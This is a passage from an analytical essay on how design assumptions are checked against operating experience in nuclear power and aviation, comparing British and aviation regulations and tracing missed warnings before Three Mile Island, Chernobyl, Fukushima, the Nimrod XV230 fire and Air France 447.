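The same telephone call could be the fastest way for the manufacturer to learn that its seals wear out early. If all contact has to pass through the design authority, a report that it misunderstands will not reach the manufacturer. As a made-up example, suppose the design authority recognises 70 per cent of important reports, and direct contact would let the manufacturer catch half of the rest. Together they would recognise 85 per cent, though the gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same kind of report.

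In its work on reactor fleets, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, calls for utilities and responsible designers to be thoroughly involved in each other's work. It also calls for fuller use of owners' groups, in which operators of the same design compare experience. The association promotes standardised reactors, so it has an interest in strong links with vendors, but the argument for pooling experience applies to any design in use at several sites.

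In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires designers and manufacturers to take the necessary steps to tell those they supply about any serious risk they discover in a design. ONR's rule therefore can't sensibly mean that a manufacturer should keep quiet about such a risk.

The rule protects the decision step of the feedback loop but, read literally, also restricts the reporting and interpretation steps. A company could keep most of the protection while letting operators and manufacturers talk freely, provided they copied in the design authority and changed nothing without its approval. An inspector would then look for unapproved changes and would not treat an unrecorded conversation as a failing in itself. ONR does not draw this distinction, and it gives no evidence on how often bypassing the design authority has caused harm or how often direct contact has prevented it.

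### The manufacturer's duties in aviation

An airliner's type certificate is the regulator's finding that the design meets safety requirements. It also gives the holder, usually the manufacturer, duties that last as long as the aircraft fly.

Part 21 of the European rules on initial airworthiness sets out the duties of the holder of a design approval. The holder must run a system to collect, investigate and analyse reports of faults and other occurrences in order to find adverse trends. It must report a possible unsafe condition to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) within 72 hours of identifying it, then investigate and tell the agency what it proposes to do. European operators must report dangerous conditions to the manufacturer as well as to the authorities, so the manufacturer does not have to rely on airlines to volunteer the information.

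The main American rule, section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is narrower. The manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a failure, malfunction or defect that has led to any of thirteen listed occurrences, such as an engine failure, a fire caused by faulty equipment, or the loss of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer determines that such a failure has occurred, and the rule sets no deadline for that determination. Airlines separately report serious faults to the FAA.

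Section 21.3 also exempts a manufacturer from reporting a failure that it determines was caused by improper maintenance or use. If mechanics at several airlines fitted the same part backwards, the manufacturer could reasonably call each case improper maintenance. But the repeated mistakes would be evidence that the designers were wrong to assume mechanics would fit it correctly. Because of the exception, the FAA doesn't receive reports about plain carelessness, but the manufacturer has to judge whether its own design is at fault before a report is due. The FAA may still learn of the problem, since airlines report failures too and accidents have their own reporting rules. Europe's test is broader, asking whether something could be unsafe, and leaves manufacturers less room to exclude such cases.

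### How a change gets back to the airlines

A manufacturer that has found a remedy usually describes it in a service bulletin, which gives instructions to operators. Airlines can generally decide whether to follow these instructions. For serious problems, the regulator issues a legally binding airworthiness directive. The FAA does so when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. If a design or manufacturing defect caused the condition, the manufacturer must supply the data needed to write the directive.

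Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in a hinge on one aircraft. The airline reports it, and the manufacturer finds that hinges from that batch crack after about 8,000 flights. The manufacturer proposes an inspection at 5,000 flights and a stronger replacement. The regulator checks the reasoning and issues a directive that names the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the work and the deadline. Every operator of those aircraft has to comply, including airlines that have never seen a crack. An airline can propose another way to remove the danger, but must get approval before using it. Authorities in other countries where the same aircraft are registered normally adopt the directive or issue their own.

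Directives can require a new procedure as well as a new part. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA used one to change the instructions to pilots without changing the design. The return step can work quickly in this way, but a directive can't ensure that a crew will remember a new procedure in an emergency. Some directives also require airlines to send their inspection results to the manufacturer, which starts the loop again with better information.

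The table compares the two regimes. The nuclear column follows ONR's expectations for civil sites, which are more detailed than the IAEA's.

| Step | Nuclear power in Britain | Aviation in Europe and the US |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Site staff run the plant, and the licensee compares its performance with the safety case | Crews and mechanics find faults in service |
| Report | Operators tell the design authority about planned changes; ONR's guide sets no deadline | Airlines report serious faults; manufacturers report to the regulator within 24 hours (US) or 72 hours (Europe) |
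| Interpret | The design authority, with help from responsible designers | The manufacturer, with the regulator checking its reasoning |
| Decide | The design authority approves or rejects changes, but can only recommend a suspension | The manufacturer proposes a remedy, and the regulator decides whether to make it compulsory |
| Return | The licensee changes its own plant, procedures and records | A directive binds every operator of the affected aircraft and sets a deadline |

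Neither regime lets the designers stop a running system. The nuclear design authority has to convince its own company to act, while the aircraft manufacturer can ask a regulator to order its customers to act. The manufacturer has the advantage of hearing from every airline that flies the model, but because it sold the aircraft, a finding that the design is unsafe may be very expensive for it. A nuclear licensee has less reason to defend the original designers, though it loses income whenever the plant is shut.

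The nuclear industry has considered adopting aviation's approach to design approval. The World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management* (2013) credits internationally standardised design approval with a major part in the fall in fatal air accidents. According to World Nuclear News, the task force behind the report wanted reactor designers to have more responsibility throughout the lives of their plants. The report's explanation for the fall in accidents is open to dispute, because aircraft also improved through the many millions of flying hours that Downer emphasises, and reactors cannot acquire that experience by adopting aviation's approval rules.

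The IAEA advisers expected a move in this direction if vendors began selling many identical reactors. They thought the design authority's role would then become more important, because somebody would have to decide whether a change at one plant should apply to all its copies, and make sure that every operator heard about the experience behind it. Fleets of identical reactors have been slow to appear. The World Nuclear Association later reported in *Harmonization of Reactor Design* that progress towards internationally accepted standard designs had been limited because national regulators still interpreted basic safety principles differently.

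### What an inspector can and cannot find out

An organisation that complies with these rules has someone who holds design authority, a channel for reports, and a record of changes. Without these, it could hardly show that its design assumptions are current, and an investigator would struggle to find out which step had failed.

It is harder to tell whether the assumptions are still true. ONR's guide lists 43 points for inspectors to consider. Most concern whether an arrangement, a record or a competence is in place, although a few concern whether a process is effective or whether there is evidence of learning. None covers how long a site waits for an answer to a report, or how many design assumptions have turned out to be false. A company could satisfy nearly all of them while its engineers misread the site's reports.

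Plants can also lose design knowledge without anybody noticing. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) describes gaps in this knowledge that operators have been finding since the 1980s. Poor control of changes and records usually causes them. The gaps may cause no trouble in daily running and come to light only when the owner wants to raise the plant's power, replace major equipment or extend its life. Licensed plants have therefore run for years without a complete account of why they were designed as they were.

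Recovering that account is expensive, and some owners have abandoned the attempt or drastically cut it back. The IAEA warns that any attempt at complete reconstruction will probably fail, and advises owners to choose a manageable scope. An inspector could do the same on a smaller scale by picking ten design assumptions, asking the design authority what value it uses for each, and then checking the current values on site.

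## Inquiries into Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After a major accident, investigators compare a design's assumptions with the real plant far more thoroughly than a routine inspector can, and they often read internal memos. They did this after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In each case, people who could influence the design had seen evidence against a crucial assumption at least eighteen months before the accident, so the feedback process failed after the information had reached them.

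### Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox made the reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and the utility Metropolitan Edison ran it. Water under high pressure cooled the core. No instrument showed the crew how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the cooling system's pressure. They were trained to expect the pressure and the level in this tank to fall together if the system leaked.

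This is true of most leaks, but not of a leak at the top of the pressuriser. A relief valve there opens when the pressure is too high and should then close again. If it sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure falls. The hot water around the core then begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level on the gauge rises while the system is losing water. Crews had learned to fear an overfull pressuriser, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. They were therefore likely to cut back the emergency pumps when the core needed the water.

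The crew at Three Mile Island did this on 28 March 1979, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the plant's procedures for handling leaks and operating the pressuriser because they could lead operators to do the wrong thing. It also found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event.

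One warning came from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power. After about twenty minutes the crew stopped the leak by closing another valve, and the core was undamaged.

That November, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that the company might not be giving its customers enough guidance about these pumps. He proposed a rule for when a crew could turn them off. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly given their training, which assumed that pressure and level would move together. The colleague had identified the false assumption, but he used it to defend the operators and did not question the training.

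In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, made the case more forcefully, warning that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The department that dealt with customers reasonably objected that if crews left the pumps on, as he proposed, they might fill the whole system with water and damage it. It asked another department to settle the question, but nobody had done so when the accident happened, thirteen months after Dunn's warning. The President's Commission concluded that the accident might not have happened if the company had acted on the warning.

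Operations staff had noticed and reported the problem, and two engineers had interpreted it correctly. The feedback process failed at the manufacturer's decision, between the office that understood the reactor and the office that wrote to customers. Neither office operated a plant. The correction would have required only a new instruction and some training.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants of the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. These cases were more than enough for the company to see the pattern, but it did not tell its customers about them or draw attention to them in its own training programme, so the crew at Three Mile Island did not benefit from them.

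### Chernobyl

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of what the designers of Chernobyl knew. It includes a report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which compared the reactor with the safety rules in force when it was designed. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a 7-metre-high core of graphite blocks. The graphite helps sustain the chain reaction. Water runs through channels in the graphite to cool the fuel, and it absorbs some of the neutrons that the reaction needs.

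Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods into the core from above. Each rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons strongly, and most had a length of graphite, called the displacer, hanging below that section. When operators pulled a rod out, the displacer replaced the absorbing section in the channel and kept most of the water out, so that moving the rod changed the reaction more.

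The graphite displacer was shorter than the core. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod came down, the displacer replaced the water at the bottom, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up for a few seconds. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so the displacer took about three seconds to travel the 1.25 metres, and the rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

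A single rod would have made little difference, but inserting the rods together in an emergency was dangerous when operators had withdrawn nearly all 211 of them. Rods that are already partly inserted begin to absorb more neutrons as soon as they move, and can outweigh the effect of the fully withdrawn rods. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The table gives the results that the Shteynberg commission took from research done after the accident. The unit β is the share of neutrons that emerge with a short delay. If a reactor's excess reactivity exceeds 1 β, its power can multiply without those delayed neutrons, far too fast for any rod to stop.

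| Operating reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Reduction of less than 1 β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods, below the minimum | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The reactor was designed on the assumption that pressing the emergency button would always slow the reaction. In November and December 1983, engineers saw in start-up tests that it might not. The tests were at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl 4, the reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986.

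The commissions in charge of these start-ups proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw and redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath the displacer. The project's scientific manager, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, warned of the extreme danger and thought further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer, at the design institute NIKIET, informed the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but did not do so.

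He did recommend an interim rule that operators should fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the other 61 at least half a metre inside the core. The plants did not adopt it. The Shteynberg commission thought the rule was inadequate anyway, because it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods when the operating procedures required fifteen. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten, and noted a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

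The earliest design would probably have avoided the problem. In a 1965 draft, the absorbing section of each rod was 7 metres long and covered the whole height of the core, but in the final version it was 5 metres long. Because each plant supplied a large share of its regional grid, the designers also chose an emergency system that usually reduced power in a controlled way and dropped every rod only if the plant lost all its electricity. The Shteynberg commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it maintained the electricity supply.

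#### An earlier correction that did not last

The designers also assumed that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its cooling water. When the water turns to steam, the core absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction can speed up. The designers had calculated that losing all the water would raise reactivity by 2 β at first, but that reactivity would then fall below zero. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a rise of 5 β with no such fall.

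Measurements since 1973 had also shown that steam could increase reactivity. At Leningrad 1, the first reactor of the series, the effect of steam was slightly negative when the fuel was fresh and the core contained 211 extra absorbers. With older fuel and only 32 absorbers left, it was +5.1 β. Two units at Chernobyl gave almost the same results. In 1976 the designers responded by ordering richer fuel and an additional automatic control system. The feedback loop worked as intended for a while, but as the richer fuel aged, the effect rose back towards +5 β. The fuel in Chernobyl 4 had reached a similar age by the time of the accident.

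Nobody adequately analysed the gap between the measured and design values. The correction had itself become an assumption that somebody needed to check, just as they should have checked the original.

In November 1975 an accident at Leningrad 1 released radioactivity. A commission appointed the following year recognised that the reactor's design had contributed and recommended work on a faster emergency system, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Operators at other plants never learned the real causes, and the authorities had not carried out the recommendations when Shteynberg's commission reported.

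#### What the operators knew

Operators at Chernobyl knew that they had to keep a margin of at least fifteen rods, but they thought the rule was there to help them spread power evenly through an unusually large core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the explosion, gave the same explanation in Nuclear Engineering International. He added that the reactor's documentation did not mention that the emergency system could have the opposite of its intended effect when the margin was low. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had a motive to blame the designers, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that operators had not understood why the margin mattered for safety.

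The crew also could not easily check the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value. A low margin did not trigger an alarm or an automatic shutdown. During the test the reactor was at low power and its core had accumulated xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons. To keep the reactor running, the crew withdrew more rods, and the margin fell below fifteen. When the rods went back in, the conditions matched almost every detail of the case that people had thought would never arise.

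The IAEA's advisers did not know for certain what had started the surge in power, though they thought the falling rods were probably decisive. They still criticised the operators, who changed the test procedure on the spot and put the rods in positions from which even well-designed rods could not have shut the reactor down quickly.

The feedback loop at Chernobyl therefore failed at the decision and again at the return. The interpretation was also incomplete, because the designers knew about the effect but did not work out how severe its consequences could be. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced changes that included doubling the minimum margin to thirty rods, keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and adding fixed absorbers. Engineers later fitted an emergency system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. They had proposed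 many of these improvements before 1986, so ignorance of the remedy is not a convincing excuse.

### Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant and was responsible for its design. In the 1960s it assumed the highest tsunami would be about 3.1 metres, the height a wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The buildings of the four reactors that later lost their power supplies stood about 10 metres above sea level.

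TEPCO twice raised the design-basis tsunami height for Fukushima, from 3.1 to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1 metres. Both revisions kept the older belief that the ocean trench off Fukushima would not produce a very large tsunami. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, judge that the designers had grossly underestimated the earthquake that might send a tsunami towards this coast. An official who saw the design height rise twice could easily have concluded that the review process was working.

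In October 1991, seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into the basement of the Unit 1 turbine building at Fukushima Daiichi and disabled an emergency generator. Former employees later told journalists that an engineer had warned his superiors that a tsunami could do the same. TEPCO improved the doors to the generator rooms but left the generators in the basement. Ron Westrum would probably call this a local repair, because the company dealt with leaking pipes even though the leak had shown that any water in the basement, including water from the sea, could disable the backup power.

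#### The 2008 calculation

In 2002 the government's earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had to decide how to handle this opinion when it rechecked its plants against newer earthquake standards. In spring 2008, at the request of TEPCO's headquarters, engineers calculated that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami of about 15.7 metres at the site. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) gave the calculated height as more than 15 metres and the height of the actual tsunami on 11 March 2011 as 14 to 15 metres.

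On 10 June 2008, engineers first briefed Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, on the result. At a second meeting, on 31 July, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for further study before changing anything. Masao Yoshida, who ran the headquarters department concerned, took part in the decision. He became the site superintendent in 2010 and led the emergency response the following year.

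TEPCO later described the calculation as hypothetical. The society's method did not include tsunamis from the trench off Fukushima, and there was not yet an agreed model of the earthquake that would cause one. The company made its request in June 2009, about a year after the calculation. TEPCO said it was sending the regulator interim reports on earthquake safety at its Fukushima plants during the same period, but left its tsunami findings for later.

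These scientific uncertainties were real, and it was sensible to ask specialists for help. But if nobody had a model for tsunamis from that part of the trench, TEPCO had no good grounds for relying on a design height that left them out. It could have protected the switchgear from flooding or moved a generator uphill while it waited for the study, but it did neither. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the company told its regulator about the calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

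The feedback process failed between interpretation and decision. A request for more research looks like a decision, and may be a good one if it has a deadline and temporary protection. Without them, the old assumption remains in force until the experts finish.

#### What the courts decided

The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "profoundly man-made" and thought that people could and should have foreseen it, as IBTimes UK reported in *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. The courts were more reluctant to accept this view.

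In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. It accepted the lower courts' finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size on the evidence they had. In June the Tokyo High Court came to a similar view in a civil case and overturned a 2022 judgment ordering former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen.

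Kurokawa and the judges answered different questions. The judges had to decide whether particular people had evidence strong enough to create a legal duty, which in the criminal case could have meant stopping the plant. A design authority can act on much weaker evidence. One disputed calculation may not justify closing a plant, but it can easily justify better doors. The acquittals therefore don't show that the 6.1 metre assumption was sound in 2011, though they make it harder to claim that everyone who saw the 15.7 metre figure must have known it was right.

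### Did headquarters ignore the site?

These three accidents fit badly with the familiar account of such disasters, in which the people at the plant knew about the danger and a distant head office would not listen.

| | Three Mile Island 2 | Chernobyl 4 | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assumption | Pressuriser level shows whether the system has enough water | Emergency shutdown always slows the reaction | No tsunami higher than 5.7 m, later 6.1 m |
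| Contrary evidence | Valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Start-up tests, November and December 1983 | Trial calculation of about 15.7 m, spring 2008 |
| Who had it | Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox; the NRC | Chief designer, Kurchatov Institute, start-up commissions | Engineers and managers at TEPCO headquarters |
| Who could act | Babcock & Wilcox, the utility or the NRC | Chief designer and the ministries | TEPCO or its regulator |
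| Time before the accident | 18 months | Almost two and a half years | Almost three years |
| Where the loop broke | Decision | Decision and return | Decision |

At Three Mile Island, the manufacturer had a warning that it did not pass on, while the crew had none to send. At Chernobyl, the start-up commission knew about the problem with the control rods, but the operators on duty more than two years later did not understand the danger. At Fukushima, the important knowledge about the tsunami came from an analysis at headquarters, and staff at the site could not have gained it by watching the sea. The 1991 flood at Fukushima is the best evidence for the familiar account, but it concerned the generators, and the warning about tsunamis comes from employees' later recollections.

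A better reporting channel from site to head office would have helped little in these cases. Leveson's theory predicts trouble when designers lack feedback, but these designers had feedback. Her theory does fit the crews, who misunderstood the plant because nobody had told them what the designers knew. Schein would expect engineers to misread reports from operators. One of Kelly's colleagues arguably did, but Dunn and the scientists at the Kurchatov Institute understood the reports they received well enough.

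Responsibility for design and operation also differed between the three accidents. An American utility had bought its reactor from a separate manufacturer, Soviet institutes designed reactors for state-run plants, and TEPCO was responsible for both design and operation. None of these arrangements ensured that known hazards were corrected. Nuclear rules generally make one company responsible for everything, but at Fukushima neither this nor moving a manager from headquarters to the site led TEPCO to move the generators out of the basement. Yoshida already knew of the 15.7 metre tsunami estimate when he arrived at the site in 2010, but the official design height was still 6.1 metres when the tsunami came.

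Separation was still harmful. Dunn needed another department's agreement before anyone would write to the customers, and the chief designer's recommendation had to pass through several Soviet organisations before reaching a control room. The operators at both plants could have used the knowledge immediately, but they were the last to get it.

### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at reconstructing how an accident happened. Dunn wrote his memo thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, so nobody can dismiss it as hindsight. The 1983 start-up tests, which preceded the Chernobyl accident, are similarly strong evidence. Investigators can use records like these to find out who knew what on a given date and which action would have interrupted the sequence of events.

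Inquiries depend on getting the records. The IAEA's advisers wrote their first report on Chernobyl in 1986, within weeks of a meeting at which Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. Western analysts began to suspect the flaw when they could not otherwise reproduce the surge in power, and Soviet experts acknowledged it publicly in 1987. In their second report, in 1992, the advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat or using all eight cooling pumps at once.

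Shteynberg told *Nuclear Engineering International* that even then, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute had refused to give his commission the data recorded by the reactor's instruments. Both institutes had a stake in the commission's findings. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* names them among the bodies behind another Soviet report, which INSAG-7 also reprints. The two Soviet reports give a completely different picture from the 1986 account. A design authority that investigates its own design has the best knowledge for working out what went wrong, but also a strong motive not to find fault with the design.

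Selection is a more basic problem. Each of these inquiries began with a disaster and then found a neglected warning, but none counted the neglected warnings at plants that had no accident. That count is needed to judge how much the finding means. Suppose that 60 per cent of all reactors have a neglected warning on file and that such warnings have no connection with accidents. The chance that three reactors picked at random would all have one is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so finding three out of three would be unremarkable. If only 10 per cent of reactors had one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and the same finding would be striking.

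The inquiries contain a few comparisons. Every RBMK had the same kind of control rods in 1986, and the chief designer had broken the same promise to all the plants, but only one reactor exploded. At Davis-Besse, the valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, but the core survived because the reactor was at low power and the operators responded more quickly. Whether a failure of operational feedback leads to an accident also depends on other things, including luck.

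Hindsight also makes the 15.7 metre calculation stand out from the other warnings. It came close to the tsunami's real height, but this was partly a coincidence, because it assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one in 2011. In an earlier case, in 2022, the Supreme Court found that a sea wall designed from the calculation would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. Watertight rooms or a generator on higher ground might have done more, but choosing between these remedies is much easier now than it was in 2008.

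The Tokai 2 plant, further down the same coast, is a useful case because no disaster drew attention to it. In 2007 the local prefecture published a higher estimate of the tsunami risk, and the plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power, began raising the walls around its seawater pumps. The work was almost finished when the tsunami struck in March 2011. Water got in through an unsealed section and flooded the cooling pump for one of the three emergency generators, which disabled that generator. The other two kept running, and the crew brought the reactor safely to cold shutdown.

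## Inquiries into Nimrod, Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

At Fukushima the design authority and operations belonged to one company. In aviation a pilot's report usually has to pass from one organisation to another, and sometimes through a ministry or a regulator, before anyone can change the aircraft. Investigators have traced how organisations handled such reports before an RAF Nimrod caught fire in 2006, before Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, and before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. All 588 people aboard the four aircraft died.

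When Air France 447 and the second 737 MAX crashed, Airbus and Boeing already knew that something was wrong, and work on a remedy had begun. The Nimrod's history is less clear-cut, because much of the evidence never reached the engineers who could have used it.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a military patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said the immediate cause was leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe, and the deeper causes were organisational.

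The pipe was the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut one down in flight and restart it. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, describes the duct running through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool, close to fuel pipes with many couplings. The design was safe only if fuel never reached hot metal.

Later changes made this assumption harder to satisfy. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a copy of the Review's executive summary, dates the cross-feed duct to about 1969. British Aerospace connected another hot duct in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. With that equipment, relief valves on a tank could release fuel in flight.

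By the 2000s four organisations shared the work on the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, was the design authority. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed support for the fleet and was BAE's customer. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser. The RAF flew the aircraft and had to tolerate its fuel leaks.

According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the Nimrod fleet had 0.5 leaks per thousand flying hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000. On an aircraft that flew 400 hours a year, mechanics would have gone from seeing a leak every five years to seeing one about every nine months. They might have noticed that the aircraft was getting worse, but only somebody who added up the figures for the fleet could have seen the sevenfold rise, and nobody was analysing the trend.

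Some of the figures apparently existed. *Nimrod Information*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes a QinetiQ report that the staff who carried out major services on Nimrods had mapped the leaks from one service to the next. The maps showed recurring problems, but neither the project team nor BAE seemed to know about the detail in them. A forum post is weak evidence, although this one fits the lack of trend analysis. If the quotation is accurate, the feedback loop broke at the report step because the contract did not require the servicing staff to send the maps.

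Better leak records might not have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most probably came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source. The leaks were a good reason to look at the bay, but fixing every coupling would not have prevented an overflow.

In November 2004, 22 months before XV230 caught fire, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called this a missed wake-up call. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry treated such incidents as one-offs. The ministry did not consider what fuel leaks on its Harriers and Tornados might mean for the Nimrod, or work out what the burst duct meant for the Nimrod's safety case. The safety case was still unfinished, so a correction would have been easy to include.

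### Thirty years without a fire

Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. It was meant to find dangers like the hot duct. BAE Systems listed the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and then classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

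The project team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, admitted at the inquest that his team had made mistakes in the hazard assessment, Army Technology reported. He said having fuel couplings and a hot pipe in the same compartment was a "fundamental design flaw".

Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though their assumption was not absurd. John Downer, whose account of airliner reliability rests on long service, would agree that decades of flying can reveal what no calculation can.

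A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire has 300,000 fire-free hours. If fires occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of such a record is e^(−300,000r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is about one fire per 100,000 hours. The record is therefore good evidence only against rates higher than that. At one fire per 100,000 hours, the same fleet would have one fire on average in its next ten years, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

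The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stays the same, but the Nimrod changed. Only flying after 1989 tested the permanent refuelling equipment. If only 16 of the 30 years count, the record covers 160,000 hours and can't rule out a rate that would produce nearly two fires in the next ten years. The leak rate had also risen, so the early years provided little evidence about the later ones. The service record also included XV227's burst duct, but anyone counting only lost aircraft could leave it out.

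The belief was convenient because the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years and senior staff were busy with reorganisation. Because the Nimrod's replacement was delayed, XV230 was probably still flying after it should have been scrapped or converted. Haddon-Cave nevertheless rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he thought the problems came from structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

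Haddon-Cave's report contained 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, more attention to old aircraft, and shorter safety cases that the ministry would write itself. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, set out plans for a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Bringing safety cases in-house should stop a ministry from buying a document that nobody reads, but it doesn't give the ministry the designer's knowledge, and the ministry itself made the error that led to H73 being classed as "tolerable".

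The Ministry of Defence had already stopped air-to-air refuelling on the fleet and added inspections. From November 2006 crews had to report every fuel leak, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*, and within two years of the crash they had reported more than 300. An earlier ministerial answer, which a user copied to *Nimrod Information*, gave only 25 for the six months to March 2007 and added that none had compromised safety. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them can't establish that leaks were becoming more frequent. But the reports gave the ministry a leak count that it had lacked and should have been tracking since the 1980s.

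### Air France 447

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure its speed. Alarms sounded and the autopilot switched off. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) recounts that the pilots then put the aircraft into a climb that made it stall, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. All 228 people on board died.

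A blocked probe need not be dangerous, because pilots have a procedure for unreliable speed readings. They hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings return. The aircraft's safety therefore depended on the assumption that crews would recognise the problem and follow the procedure, even at night and in a storm.

Air France crews had reported several brief losses of speed readings at cruising height since May 2008, a year before the accident, and other airlines had similar cases. Air France raised the cases with Airbus, which suspected ice in the probes. EASA also reviewed the reports and concluded in March 2009 that it did not need to order airlines to replace the probes. Airbus and EASA believed a trained crew could handle the failure.

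Their reasoning was similar to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". In the earlier incidents the readings had come back and the aircraft had landed safely, which seemed to confirm that crews could cope. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, examined such incidents after the crash and found that crews had repeatedly survived without applying the procedure. It listed among the causes of the accident that no feedback system had detected and corrected this.

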